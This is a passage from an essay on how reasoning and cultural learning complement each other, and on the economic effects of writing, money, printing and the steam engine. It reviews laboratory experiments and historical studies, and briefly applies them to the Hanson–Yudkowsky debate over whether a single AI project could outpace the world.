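Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, measured the effects of reasoning and of learning from others separately. They had 300 students play a 45-minute computer game in which players combined six basic resources into tools, used those to make better tools, and eventually cut and decorated logs for a totem pole. Some students played alone. Others played in groups of six and could look up how the rest had made each item. For comparison, Derex and Boyd ran bots that combined items at random, also alone and in groups. The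 average scores were:

| | Alone | In groups of six |
|---|---|---|
| Random bots | 51 | 99 |
| Students | 181 | 1,461 |

A student working alone scored about 3.5 times as much as a lone bot, and being in a group roughly doubled a bot's score. If the two advantages had simply multiplied, students in groups would have scored about seven times as much as a lone bot, but they scored nearly 29 times as much. In this game, reasoning and learning from others were complements, like Amodei's planes and pilots, so we can't say how much of the result is due to each. Derex and Boyd admit that the game favoured people who could draw on everyday intuitions about objects, and they expect a smaller gap between humans and bots on a task as hard to understand as building a kayak.

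The results also depended on how information flowed. When the students in a group could see what others had made but not how, the average fell to 654. Six players with partial contact averaged 1,275, close to the fully connected groups. All of them built a totem, compared with 87 per cent in the fully connected groups. Derex and Boyd suggest that partly separate subgroups explore more possibilities before sharing what they find.

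Six people also put in six times as many hours as one person. Derex and colleagues allowed for this when they had 570 students play the game again in 2024. Some students played alone for four 25-minute sessions on different days. Others played a single session, in chains or groups of four, so that each team also had 100 minutes in total. The lone players did best, finishing about 285 points ahead of the chains. By their last session, they needed only 3.2 minutes to rebuild what they had already discovered, while a newcomer at the end of a chain needed 8.7 minutes, more than a third of the session. Group members wasted effort repeating one another's work. In groups of four, only 34 per cent of the combinations a player tried were new to the group, compared with 45 per cent in pairs.

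An hour of thinking therefore produced less when divided among several people. But members of a group can work at the same time, and others can carry on after one dies. Derex and colleagues make a similar point, and doubt that any laboratory experiment could show what one person might achieve alone in a lifetime.

Having more people to learn from can even hinder improvement. Fay and colleagues asked 543 students to make paper planes that would fly as far as possible. Some built eight planes on their own. The rest built one plane each in a sequence of eight generations, after looking at one, two or four planes from the generation before. By the eighth plane, flight distance had increased by 1.38 metres for lone builders, 1.21 metres for those who saw one earlier plane, and 0.22 metres for those who saw two. It had fallen by 0.23 metres for those who saw four.

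The larger groups started with more varied planes, and their best planes were better, but they failed to build on them. Fay and colleagues think people couldn't keep several designs in mind at once, and they found that people in larger groups copied less accurately. But the students had to look at every plane, whereas people outside the laboratory can usually choose whom to copy. We also can't learn much about a society of thousands from a group of four. The experiment is better evidence that limited attention can hold back improvement than that large populations are bad for invention.

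### How brains and culture could grow together

If reasoning and culture are complements, evolution may have increased both at once. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, propose that brains grew because they could store and manage useful knowledge, whether their owners worked it out or copied it. They tested the idea in a simulation in which big brains are costly and only knowledge can repay the cost. An individual with a brain of size $b$ and an amount of knowledge $a$, which cannot exceed $b$, dies before reproducing with probability

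$$d=\frac{b^2}{10\,000}\,e^{-\lambda a/b}.$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how much knowledge helps survival. An empty brain of size 50 carries a 25 per cent risk of death. Filling it with knowledge lowers the risk to about 9 per cent if $\lambda$ is 1, and to about 3 per cent if $\lambda$ is 2.

The simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues started with 50 groups of ten and ran for 200,000 generations, roughly the time since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. Under most conditions, the simulated animals ended up learning mainly on their own rather than from others, but a few conditions started a feedback loop. Groups accumulated knowledge, which made larger brains a net advantage, and larger brains could hold more knowledge. More knowledge also supported larger groups, which gave each learner more people to copy. The researchers counted culture as cumulative once an individual had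 less than one chance in a thousand of reaching the group's average knowledge alone. Cooking would fit such a loop well because it is a learned skill that helped to feed the brain.

When the simulation began with animals that learned only for themselves, the loop produced cumulative culture only if copying was almost perfect. The loop also needed surroundings in which knowledge was useful, and ancestors who were fairly good at solving problems alone, since otherwise there was little worth copying. These conditions may help explain why the loop is so rare in nature. The simulation reproduces some patterns in real primates, such as the tendency of species with larger brains to live in larger groups. That makes the hypothesis plausible, but it does not show that human ancestors took this path.

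### Hanson against Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated what this means for AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Both thought machines would probably surpass human minds one day, but they disagreed about whether a single project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

Hanson estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years in the age of hunting, while the world economy doubled about every thousand years under farming and has doubled about every fifteen years under industry. He suspected that each acceleration came from better ways of sharing innovations, and he thought we had inherited a huge stock of mostly small improvements from many different people. He imagined a company called UberTool telling investors that its tools improved one another so quickly that it would soon overtake the world economy. He thought investors would rightly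 doubt this, because a firm's tools depend on innovations from everywhere else. He expected AI to advance in the same way, mostly through many teams adding and trading knowledge rather than through a single clever design.

Yudkowsky replied that the human mind is an example of such a design. Evolution modified an ape's brain over a few million years, making it about three times larger while keeping most of its basic parts, and the result was a species that builds cities. Chimpanzees did not share in the gains. He inferred that a modest improvement in how a mind works can have an enormous effect on what it achieves, and that whoever makes the improvement may not have to share the benefits. He also doubted that AI systems of different designs could easily exchange what they had learned. He noted that engineers at the time could not buy a ready-made body of knowledge and plug it into a new AI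 system.

The results from apes and toddlers partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. If the decisive change in the brain made people better at learning from others, Yudkowsky is right that a modest biological change had huge consequences, and Hanson is right that those consequences came through sharing knowledge. The long delay before farming favours Hanson. Yudkowsky could answer that people were slow because they had to pass everything on by speech and example, which would not hold back a machine. But we cannot infer from the jump from chimpanzees to humans how much a further improvement would help minds that can already learn from culture.

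### Grace's objection and the reply

In her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, compares a genius in the Stone Age with a person of average intelligence in the United States today. The genius may spend much of the day fetching water, while the modern American can order drinks and furniture from across the world. Intelligence produced much of that wealth, but it was mostly other people's, accumulated over many generations and combined with institutions that let strangers cooperate. Grace adds that today's geniuses live much like everybody else. She concludes that being as clever as one person would not by itself give an AI anything like the power of humanity.

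Her last observation is weaker than the rest, because how geniuses live is a poor measure of their effect on the world. Someone who develops a vaccine may live in an ordinary house and still save millions of lives.

A more basic reply is that culture needs minds able to learn it. A chimpanzee raised in an American home is surrounded by the same knowledge and tools as the family but can use very little of them. Animals do have culture, and some of it even accumulates. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) describes pairs of homing pigeons in which researchers repeatedly replaced the more experienced bird with a novice. The pairs' routes home still became more direct. Bighorn sheep that people had moved to unfamiliar country got better over decades at following the fresh spring grass uphill. But neither species has made anything like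 a bow and arrow. Similarly, in the totem game, playing with others made bots about twice as productive and students about eight times as productive.

Grace's two people have similar brains but inherit different cultures, while the chimpanzee and the family share a home but have different brains. Each difference has a very large effect, as we should expect if brains and culture are complements. Grace is right that among people with modern human brains, culture explains far more of the difference in living standards across history than talent does. We can't learn from either comparison what a mind much more capable than any human's would do with existing culture.

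### When learners can copy exactly

Unlike the Stone Age genius, today's AI systems start with a large share of human culture, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. This leaves out what people never write down, such as the feel of a tool in the hand. Once one system has learned something, its developer can quickly copy the whole system. In Henrich's model, exact copying reduces the typical loss $\alpha$ to zero, and the number of learners needed to keep a skill falls below one. A society of such systems would therefore never lose a technique through the death of its only expert.

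Exact copying would also avoid the relearning that held back the chains in the totem game, where newcomers spent a third of their time rebuilding what others had found. A new copy could begin where the last one stopped, much like the lone player who came back for another session. But identical systems are likely to have the same ideas and repeat one another's work, and exact copying removes the accidental variation that sometimes produces an improvement. Developers might do better to train the systems differently from one another or let them work partly apart, like the totem groups with limited contact.

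Hanson's view implies that many firms and systems would share such gains. Growth might still become extremely fast, but the whole economy would speed up together, and a project that kept its discoveries to itself would miss those of others. On Yudkowsky's view, a single project could run thousands of copies of its system that shared everything with one another and nothing with outsiders. The copies could exchange ideas among themselves as people in an economy do, and all of them could receive a better design at once. The disagreement depends largely on how much systems from rival projects would exchange. Systems that use human language can swap plans and program code, as people do, but they cannot generally transfer skills directly from one design to another.

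Grace's argument highlights the importance of access to resources and cooperation. An AI system that knows most of what people have written still needs money, laboratories, and people willing to deal with it to do much in the world, and those who control these things can refuse. A large group of AI systems could provide some of the cooperation itself by dividing up research or checking one another's work, but it would still need people or machines to mine ore and run experiments.

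## Writing, money and the printing press

The skill of making fire could die with one person because it existed only in people's heads. Writing gave people somewhere else to keep what they knew. Writing, money and printing all changed what large groups could remember, trust and share, without changing people's brains.

### How writing began

The oldest known writing comes from Uruk, a city in what is now southern Iraq, where officials were marking clay tablets by about 3200 BC. Most of the early tablets record amounts of grain, beer, livestock or labour, and nearly all the others are lists of words for trainee scribes to copy. As far as anyone knows, about 600 years passed before people wrote down stories.

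The archaeologist Denise Schmandt-Besserat traced these accounts back to small clay cones, spheres and discs, which people in the Middle East had been making since about 8000 BC. She argued that these were counting tokens and that each shape stood for an amount of a particular product. By about 3500 BC, officials were sealing tokens inside hollow clay balls, apparently to record debts. On some balls they first pressed the tokens into the soft surface, so that people could check the contents without breaking the clay. The marks made the tokens unnecessary, and a flat tablet with the same marks could replace the ball. Scribes later drew other signs with a pointed tool, and Schmandt-Besserat thought that many of these copied the shapes of more elaborate tokens.

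Many scholars accept that the signs for numbers came from tokens, but they disagree about the rest. Critics doubt that tokens kept the same meanings for thousands of years across such a large region. They also point out that sheep appear constantly in the early tablets, but tokens resembling the sign for sheep are rare. If the critics are right, people in Mesopotamia still began writing to keep accounts, but they invented most of the signs from scratch. Writing may have begun differently elsewhere. The oldest surviving Chinese texts are mostly questions that royal diviners put to ancestors and gods.

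### Money as a shared memory

Accounts record who owes what to whom. Kocherlakota (1998), in *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, argues that money does the same job, and calls it as much a technological innovation as the steam engine. In his example, John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants apples but has no bananas, so he pays John with money, which John uses to buy bananas from George. The money is George's evidence that John has done his part. Without it, John would have to give Paul the apples as a gift, and George would have no way of knowing that John deserved anything in return.

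If George could look up everything John had ever given and received, he would not need to see any money. Kocherlakota generalizes this by imagining an economy in which money is replaced by a complete record of past dealings that everyone can see. Each person has an imaginary balance, which rises when they give something and falls when they receive something. If people give only to those with a sufficient balance, everyone can end up with the same goods as they would with money.

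His more technical paper, *Money is Memory* (1996), proves that whatever people can achieve with money they can also achieve with this kind of memory, in a large class of models where nobody can force anyone to keep a promise. The reverse is not always true, because the amount of money someone holds carries much less information than a full history. Kocherlakota notes that the result can fail when people have something to hide. An insurer who saw all of a customer's medical purchases might guess that the customer was prone to heart disease and refuse to sell a policy, but could not make that guess from the customer's money.

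This memory becomes more useful as the population grows. A village of 100 people has 4,950 pairs who might owe each other something, and a town of 10,000 has almost 50 million. Nobody could remember so many debts, but a trader who accepts coins needs only to recognise them.

### Tokens among strangers

In *Money and Trust among Strangers* (2013), Camera, Casari and Bigoni tested whether worthless tokens help people cooperate. They put 448 students at Purdue University into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 32. In each round, a computer paired the students at random and made one of each pair a "producer" and the other a "consumer". A producer who helped earned 2 points and the consumer earned 20. If the producer refused, each earned 8. Except in groups of two, nobody knew whom they were paired with, but everyone could see how much cooperation there was in the group.

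The students could have cooperated fully without tokens. A player who is equally likely to have either role earns an average of 11 points a round if everyone helps and 8 if nobody does. A producer who refuses gains 6 points at once but loses 3 in every later round if the others then stop helping. Refusing therefore earns a player more only if the game is likely to end within about two more rounds. After the opening rounds, each game had a 93 per cent chance of continuing for another round, so players could expect about 13 more.

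In practice, trust fell as groups grew. *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) reports that producers without tokens helped 70.7 per cent of the time in pairs, 49.1 per cent in groups of four, and less often still in groups of 8 and 32. One reason may be that students in larger groups could rarely return a favour directly. In a group of 32, the chance of meeting the same partner twice in a row was 3.2 per cent.

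In other sessions, some students started with tokens they could offer in exchange for help. Nobody had to use or accept the tokens, but most students who cooperated did, and cooperation no longer fell as groups grew. According to *Does money inspire us to cooperate?*, a news report on the study, tokens nearly doubled cooperation in the largest groups but reduced it by 19 per cent in pairs, where people had managed better by trusting each other.

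Tokens also discouraged generosity. Without them, 45.6 per cent of producers helped for nothing, but in the sessions with tokens, only 13.9 per cent did so when the consumer had none to offer. Malory (2013) describes this as a social cost of money in *Economists find in large groups, money facilitates cooperation*.

The results partly contradict the theory that money is only a substitute for memory. In theory, the students had enough information to cooperate without tokens, but they did not trust one another to do so. Bigoni and colleagues think tokens helped because they gave everyone a simple rule to follow. They also describe an experiment in which producers in groups of four could pay to see an anonymous consumer's record. Cooperation was 37.5 per cent, compared with 48.2 per cent when there were no records. In a different game, where players could see each other's identities and histories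 for free, cooperation rose from about 59 to 81.5 per cent. People seem to use memory when it is free and they know who they are dealing with, but a record that strangers have to buy is a poor replacement for money.

The economist Paul Rubin noted that the students had lived with money all their lives. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how people who had never seen money would come to accept it. The historical evidence on how much societies need coins is also mixed. Rome used them for internal trade, while ancient Egypt did without them for most of its history.

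The tokens in the laboratory cost nothing and nobody could forge them. Outside the laboratory, money has usually needed a scarce material or some other protection against copying. Mesopotamian traders weighed out silver for some two thousand years before anyone minted coins. In the mid-fifteenth century, silver was so scarce that many mints in north-western Europe were idle. The low rate of help for consumers without tokens suggests that such a shortage could badly hurt people used to trading with money.

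### Printing and the growth of cities

Johannes Gutenberg began printing with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, in about 1450. Over the next 50 years the price of books fell by two-thirds. Yet economists have found no effect of printing on national productivity, partly because books were such a small part of the economy. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked for an effect on cities instead. He used population as a measure of prosperity, because cities had more deaths than births and could grow only by attracting migrants.

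By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 of about 1,800 European cities. Dittmar found that these cities had grown no faster than others in the century before, after allowing for size, location and political institutions. Between 1500 and 1600 they grew considerably faster. His estimates for 495 cities allow a comparison between a press and other advantages:

| Advantage | Extra population by 1600, compared with similar cities |
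|---|---|
| Printing press by 1500 | 21% |
| Navigable river | 20% |
| Atlantic port | 40% |
| National capital | 159% |

Having a printing press was associated with about as much extra growth as being on a navigable river, and with less than having an Atlantic harbour. These are correlations, but they don't suggest that access to printed knowledge mattered more than cheap transport.

Printers might have chosen cities that were about to grow. Dittmar tried to rule this out by using each city's distance from Mainz. Casting good type required a secret mixture of lead, tin and antimony, and most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early. If distance from Mainz affected growth only through printing, printing must have caused any extra growth near Mainz.

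In Dittmar's data, doubling the distance from Mainz lowered a city's chance of having a press by about 4 percentage points and its growth over the next century by about 2 per cent. Dividing the second effect by the first gives the effect of a press: 0.5 with these rounded figures and 0.58 with the exact ones. The scale is logarithmic, so 0.58 means a press made a city about 78 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Depending on the method, printing accounts for between 18 and 68 per cent of European city growth in that century. Both figures assume that cities with presses did not grow at the expense of the others, which is a strong assumption when growth came from migration.

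The larger estimate is doubtful. In 1400–1500, before printing could have had much effect, Dittmar's estimated link between distance from Mainz and growth was already in the same direction as the later one, and larger. It was not statistically significant, but only because it was less precise. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking “Distance From”*, adds that presses had reached more than 120 cities by 1480, so distance from Mainz can hardly have been much of an obstacle by 1500.

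Zhao also simulated outcomes that depended only on distance from one place, then tested whether distance from an irrelevant place appeared to matter. It did in 94 per cent of trials, but the rate would probably be lower in real data because the simulated outcomes contained no random variation. Dittmar had also repeated his test with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none gave a significant result. The smaller estimate of about 20 per cent seems safer, although it could still partly reflect printers' choice of cities.

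The advantage was also largely limited to port cities. In other cities, it was small enough to be due to chance. After 1600, cities that had adopted printing early mostly kept their lead but added little to it. In Germany, however, early adopters had fallen behind other cities by 1800, partly because of the Thirty Years War, a religious conflict that printed propaganda had helped bring about.

Dittmar thinks ports gained most because printing spread commercial skills. Between 1480 and 1550, printers published hundreds of merchants' manuals that taught arithmetic, bookkeeping and the calculation of interest, and merchants in ports had the most use for them. On this view, printing and cheap transport each made the other more valuable. Language may have mattered too. Of the books printed before 1501, 72 per cent were in Latin, and Binzel, Link and Ramachandran find that printing in the languages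 people spoke increased city growth.

Printing depended on materials as well as ideas. Paper mills existed in Islamic Spain and Sicily by the tenth century but reached Germany only after 1390. A printer who could not cast type needed equipment worth four to ten years of a craftsman's wages. Moving 21 books from Lyon to the Spanish town of Medina del Campo cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days. Print did not always spread knowledge quickly. The earliest known printed instructions for casting type appeared in 1540, and Dittmar thinks industrial techniques still travelled mainly with skilled workers.

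Gutenberg himself probably mattered less than printing did. Inventors in Avignon and Haarlem were working on similar methods, and Korean printers had already used metal type. Without him, Europe would probably have had printing somewhat later.

### Is AI more like writing or the steam engine?

Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, argue that AI belongs with writing and printing because it works on knowledge and symbols, while the steam engine replaced muscle. They think AI goes further than either, since writing stores thoughts and AI can also produce them. They express the difference in a formula for the output of mental work:

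$$P=A\,C^{\alpha}K^{\beta}E^{\gamma}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1.$$

Here $C$ is human cognitive capacity, $K$ is the knowledge people can use, $E$ is the effort they put in, and $A$ covers everything else, such as institutions. Writing and printing increase $K$, while AI multiplies $C$ and $E$.

The formula usefully separates giving people more to read from giving them more ability to think. But the ranking of technologies depends on the formula's values, and Fang and colleagues do not estimate any of them. If the three exponents are equal, doubling knowledge raises output by 26 per cent, and doubling both capacity and effort raises it by 59 per cent. If the exponent on knowledge, $\beta$, is 0.7 and the other two are 0.15 each, the increases are 62 and 23 per cent respectively. Fang and colleagues also say that a "revolution" occurs when AI raises the value of extra capacity or effort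 by more than some threshold, but they don't specify the threshold.

The formula also has no term for energy, materials or equipment, so we cannot use it to tell whether thinking or something physical is the bottleneck. Fang and colleagues stress that AI can create knowledge, but AI does not change $K$ in their equations. The feedback claim would require new knowledge to increase $K$ and help people build better AI.

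A second formula adds up the output of separate tasks, some of which AI does instead of people. This is closer to the steam engine, which also did work in people's place, and Fang and colleagues repeat the description of AI as a "steam engine of the mind". Like writing, AI works with information, but a clay tablet cannot answer a question that its scribe never considered. Like an engine, an AI system needs power, using electricity for every answer, while a tablet can stay readable for 5,000 years without any.

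Fang and colleagues expect AI's effects to arrive faster than those of earlier technologies because software spreads almost instantly. They note that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. But a technology can spread well before its effects appear. Printing presses reached 205 cities within 50 years, yet most of the growth that Dittmar attributes to them came in the following century.

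## The steam engine

Steam took even longer than printing to affect growth. Thomas Newcomen had an engine pumping water by 1712, but steam did not overtake water as Britain's main source of industrial power until about 1830. The steam engine became the best-known technology of the Industrial Revolution, the change from hand work to machines that began in Britain in the eighteenth century and spread through Europe in the nineteenth. An engine needs both fuel and people who can design it and work metal accurately. Historians disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution owed more to coal or to knowledge and skill, and their dispute is a test of the origin claim.

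Newcomen's engine relied on the seventeenth-century discovery that air has weight. Steam filled a cylinder under a piston, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the outside air pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. A rocking beam turned this movement into the upward stroke of a pump. Cooling and reheating the cylinder at every stroke wasted a lot of coal, so James Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, a design he patented in 1769.

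### The case for energy

In the 1940s, the anthropologist Leslie White argued that societies advance as they capture more energy per person or use it more efficiently. Vaclav Smil, who studies energy, has retold the history of civilisation largely as a series of new energy sources and engines, though he doesn't think energy determines everything. The historian E. A. Wrigley made the argument most precisely. He pointed out that before the Industrial Revolution, people got nearly all their energy from plants. Crops and grass fed the workers and draught animals, and trees supplied firewood and the charcoal for smelting metal. Even making iron therefore required woodland, which took up land that could not then be used to grow grain.

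*Coal and the European Industrial Revolution* (Fernihough and O'Rourke, 2014) cites Wrigley's figures, which show that making 10,000 tons of iron with charcoal meant felling 100,000 acres of woodland. By 1800, English coal supplied as much energy as 11 million acres of woodland, about a third of the country. By the 1820s, British coal supplied as much as a forest the size of the island. Coal contains energy that plants stored from sunlight millions of years ago, so mining it gave people far more energy than a year's plant growth could. On this view, clever people could make better use of what the land yielded, but only fossil fuel could free them from the land's limits. Wrigley considered coal necessary for the Industrial Revolution, though not sufficient.

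### The case for knowledge

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Nobel laureate, sees knowledge as the main cause of the Industrial Revolution. *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, explains that he links it to the scientific revolution and to a culture of curiosity and progress. England had always had coal, so coal alone cannot explain why growth sped up when it did. Mokyr thinks scarcity influences what people invent but is not the source of invention. Without coal, British inventors would have worked harder on water wheels, peat and ways of saving fuel.

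He also doubts that expensive coal could hold a country back. Before the famine of the 1840s, coal cost Irish manufacturers two to two and a half times as much as it cost British ones. But outside the metal industries, fuel made up at most 4 per cent of their costs. Mokyr calculated that expensive coal raised total costs by no more than 10 per cent, which low Irish wages should have more than offset. Gregory Clark and David Jacks estimated that replacing all of Britain's coal with Baltic timber would have cost no more than 4 per cent of national income, even in the 1860s. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal in the industrial revolution* describes their findings as admittedly speculative. Such demand would surely have made timber much more expensive, and Clark and Jacks accept that Baltic supplies would have been under strain by the 1860s.

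A small share of costs can also understate how much an industry relies on an input. Between 1875 and 1884, the British cotton industry burned ten pounds of coal for every pound of raw cotton, but coal accounted for little of the industry's spending because it was abundant and cheap.

Robert Allen, another economic historian, argues that the new machines were worth inventing in Britain because labour was expensive and coal was cheap. Suppose a machine replaces three workers and burns ten tons of coal a year. With wages at £30 a year and coal at £3 a ton, it saves £90 in wages and uses £30 of coal. With wages at £15 and coal at £9, it saves £45 and uses £90 of coal, so it isn't worth developing. Allen's argument explains why equally clever people elsewhere might not have built engines. It also explains how engines spread, since each improvement in efficiency made them profitable in places where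 coal cost more.

### Coalfields and cities

Fernihough and O'Rourke (2021) used the growth of European cities between 1300 and 1900 to test whether being near coal began to matter once people had engines and coke-fired furnaces. The 2014 version of their paper covers 2,147 cities and measures each one's distance from the nearest of 124 major coalfields. They compared each city with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent advantages such as a good harbour. They also allowed for national trends, soil, rivers and access to the sea.

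Before 1750, cities near coalfields grew no faster than others, but afterwards they grew much faster. Mining companies might have opened coalfields near cities that were already growing, so Fernihough and O'Rourke repeated the test using distance from Carboniferous rocks, which often contain coal. The estimated effect was larger, probably because the original measure of access to coal was imprecise.

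In the 2014 version, Fernihough and O'Rourke attributed about 60 per cent of the growth of Europe's city population between 1750 and 1900 to coal-using technologies. They estimated how large each city would have been in 1900 without its advantage from coal, then compared the total with the actual one. They measured growth on a logarithmic scale, so if the city population had quadrupled, a 60 per cent share would mean that it would have grown by only 74 per cent without these technologies.

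The 60 per cent figure is much less secure than the finding that cities near coal grew faster. Fernihough and O'Rourke describe a calculation that treats a city as having no advantage from coal if it lies 10,000 kilometres from a coalfield, farther than any city in Europe. They chose that distance for convenience. It doesn't affect the estimated link between coal and growth, but it strongly affects the 60 per cent. If they had used 1,000 kilometres, the estimated benefit to a city 100 kilometres from a coalfield would have been half as large on the same scale. Like Dittmar's totals for printing, the figure also assumes that coal cities did not grow at the expense of others.

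City size is also an imperfect measure of coal's economic value. *Coal Smoke, City Growth, and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* (Hanlon 2020) found that pollution from industrial coal substantially slowed the growth of British cities between 1851 and 1911. Some cities may therefore have gained more industry from coal than their populations suggest.

### Mechanics and mills

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023) reached a very different result for England in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*. They asked why industry grew much faster in some counties than in others between the 1760s and the 1830s, when the textile industry declined in the prosperous south and boomed in the poorer north.

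An earlier version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020), gives the details. Their main outcome was the share of men in each of England's 41 counties who worked in textiles in 1831. To estimate how many skilled mechanics each county had produced before then, they used the 1851 census to count mechanics and toolmakers in their sixties by county of birth. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s.

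Mechanical skill, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explained about 70 per cent of the variation in textile share between counties. Other things being equal, a county with 10 per cent more mechanics had a textile share about 21 per cent larger, and one with 10 per cent higher wages had a share about 44 per cent smaller. Literacy and distance from coal explained almost none of the rest, though the measure of literacy was crude because it came from convicts.

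Cause and effect might run the other way, with textile mills attracting or training the mechanics. To address this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which were lower where many skilled masters competed for apprentices. Counties with low fees later had more mechanics, and using the fees to predict skill gave a similar but less precise estimate of its effect on textiles. Because the study covers only 41 counties, some other local advantage could still account for part of the result.

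The history of the machines suggests that skill was important. Newcomen could not get his engine to work properly until Birmingham's metalworkers helped him. Watt built an experimental engine in Scotland in 1768, but its cylinder fitted badly, and he made little progress until he moved to Birmingham in 1774. The ironmaster John Wilkinson then supplied him with accurate cylinders. When asked what most hindered building engines, Watt replied, "It is always smith-work." Cotton machines needed precise gears, which insurers listed as "clockmaker's work". In one mill in 1799, insurers valued this work at £950, compared with £350 for the equipment that supplied the power.

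### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the dates. Spinning took little power, and steam drove at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton spinning in 1800. The horsepower installed in Britain shows how late steam took over:

| Year | Steam | Other sources | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 135,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 185,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 240,000 | 90% |
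| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 183,000 | 98% |

The English study mostly covers the period before 1831, while the European one continues to 1900, when industry depended on steam. Living far from a coalfield was also less of a handicap in England than in many parts of Europe, because ships and canals carried coal to much of the country.

Coal also helped produce the skills that Kelly and colleagues credit. Ironworkers, toolmakers and watchmakers needed cheap heat, and generations of them learned their trades near coalfields. In the 2020 figures, a county twice as far from coal had between a fifth and a quarter fewer mechanics. When researchers compare counties with equal skill, they leave out any benefit that coal brought by creating skill. Kelly and colleagues recognise this. They call coal vital for heat but unimportant for powering early textile machines. Nearness to coal did predict employment in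 metal manufacturing, where the share of workers was about a third smaller in a county twice as far away. The number of mechanics made no clear difference to that share.

English industry grew where labour was cheap, which counts against Allen's explanation. But Allen was explaining why machines appeared in Britain and not in other countries, and a comparison within England cannot settle that. Kelly and colleagues add that unskilled English workers earned more than French ones but also produced more, so employers paid no more for the same work. Highly skilled workers were cheaper in England than in France. Mokyr (2021) credits Britain's apprenticeships with producing its unusual technical competence.

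### Readers of the Encyclopédie

Literacy may be the wrong test of whether knowledge mattered, because very few people designed or installed machines. In *Human Capital and Industrialization*, Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2015) used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work that covered science and manufacturing as well as philosophy, as a sign of advanced knowledge in eighteenth-century France. One of its publishers secretly kept a list of sales of a cheaper edition printed between 1777 and 1779. Even this edition cost about 26 weeks of a carpenter's wages.

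In their working paper, Squicciarini and Voigtländer matched the list to 193 French cities. Between 1750 and 1850, cities with many subscribers for their size grew by about 35 per cent more than similar cities with none. Growth in the two groups did not clearly differ in the half-century before 1750. Literacy, general book sales and distance from coal did not predict growth. The coal result is compatible with the European study, because Fernihough and O'Rourke's simpler estimates show that, outside the United Kingdom, coal mattered only after 1850.

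Squicciarini and Voigtländer treat subscriptions as a sign of where scientifically minded people lived, and do not think the books themselves made cities grow. Cities that had scientific societies before 1750 had more subscribers and also grew faster later, so the interest in science probably came before the growth. An 1840s survey of more than 14,000 French firms supports their explanation. In places with more subscribers, firms were more productive in innovative industries but not in older ones.

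Wealth could still explain some of this, since subscribers were mostly well off and could pay for machines. The number of noble families did not predict growth by itself, which makes wealth alone an unlikely explanation. But nobility is a rough measure of wealth, and Squicciarini and Voigtländer accept that money and knowledge probably worked together. Their results suggest that in this period a small group with technical knowledge mattered more to growth than average schooling did. This supports the leverage claim to some extent, but only for technical knowledge in places where people could use it.

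### What steam saved

None of these studies measures how much the steam engine was worth. To estimate the value of a technology, economic historians often use the "social saving", which Robert Fogel made famous in 1964 with a study of American railways. It is the extra cost of doing the same work by the next best method. Suppose trains carry 10 million tons of goods for £1 a ton, and canal boats could have carried them for £1.50. The social saving is £5 million, or 1 per cent of a national income of £500 million. Fogel found a small saving and concluded that railways had not been indispensable to American growth.

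The method can overstate the benefit, because people would send fewer goods at canal prices. It can also miss large gains. Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg later estimated a much larger benefit from American railways by allowing for firms that had been producing too little. If cheaper transport leads a factory to spend another £100 on labour and materials, and it uses them to make goods worth £130, the economy gains £30 on top of the saving in freight. Fogel's calculation leaves this out because it assumes that the last £100 a factory spends produces only £100 of goods.

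Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, combined social savings with growth accounting, a way of dividing economic growth among its sources. The contribution of steam to the growth of output per worker is roughly

$$s\,g_K+\gamma\,g_A.$$

Here $s$ is the share of national income paid for the use of steam engines, and $g_K$ is the growth rate of steam power per worker. The second term covers improvements in the engines, where $\gamma$ is steam power's share of output and $g_A$ is the yearly fall in its real cost. If $s$ is 1 per cent and steam power per worker grows by 5 per cent a year, the first term adds only 0.05 percentage points to annual growth.

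The working paper, Crafts (2003), shows how to calculate the second term. In 1900 prices, a horsepower of steam cost £7.90 a year in 1870 and £4.00 in 1910. Multiplying the saving of £3.90 by 9.659 million horsepower gives about £37.7 million, or 1.84 per cent of national income. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points a year.

Steam contributed very little to Britain's growth before 1830, when engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Its contribution peaked in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, after engineers had developed reliable high-pressure engines and investors had built the main railways. Electricity also took decades to raise growth. Even at its peak, steam contributed less than the 0.68 percentage points a year that computers and communications equipment added to growth in the United States between 1974 and 1990.

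These figures are not estimates of how Britain would have grown without steam. Crafts points out that such an estimate would require knowing what else people would have invested in. He also leaves out indirect benefits, such as those of concentrating factories in large towns, which he thinks may have been important after 1850. His results are compatible with coal having had a large effect on cities. He measured the effect of steam on output per worker, whereas Fernihough and O'Rourke measured the effect of all the new uses of coal, including iron smelting, on the number of people in cities. Coal could have allowed Britain to employ and house many more people even if it did much less to raise output per worker.

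### Better engines and more coal

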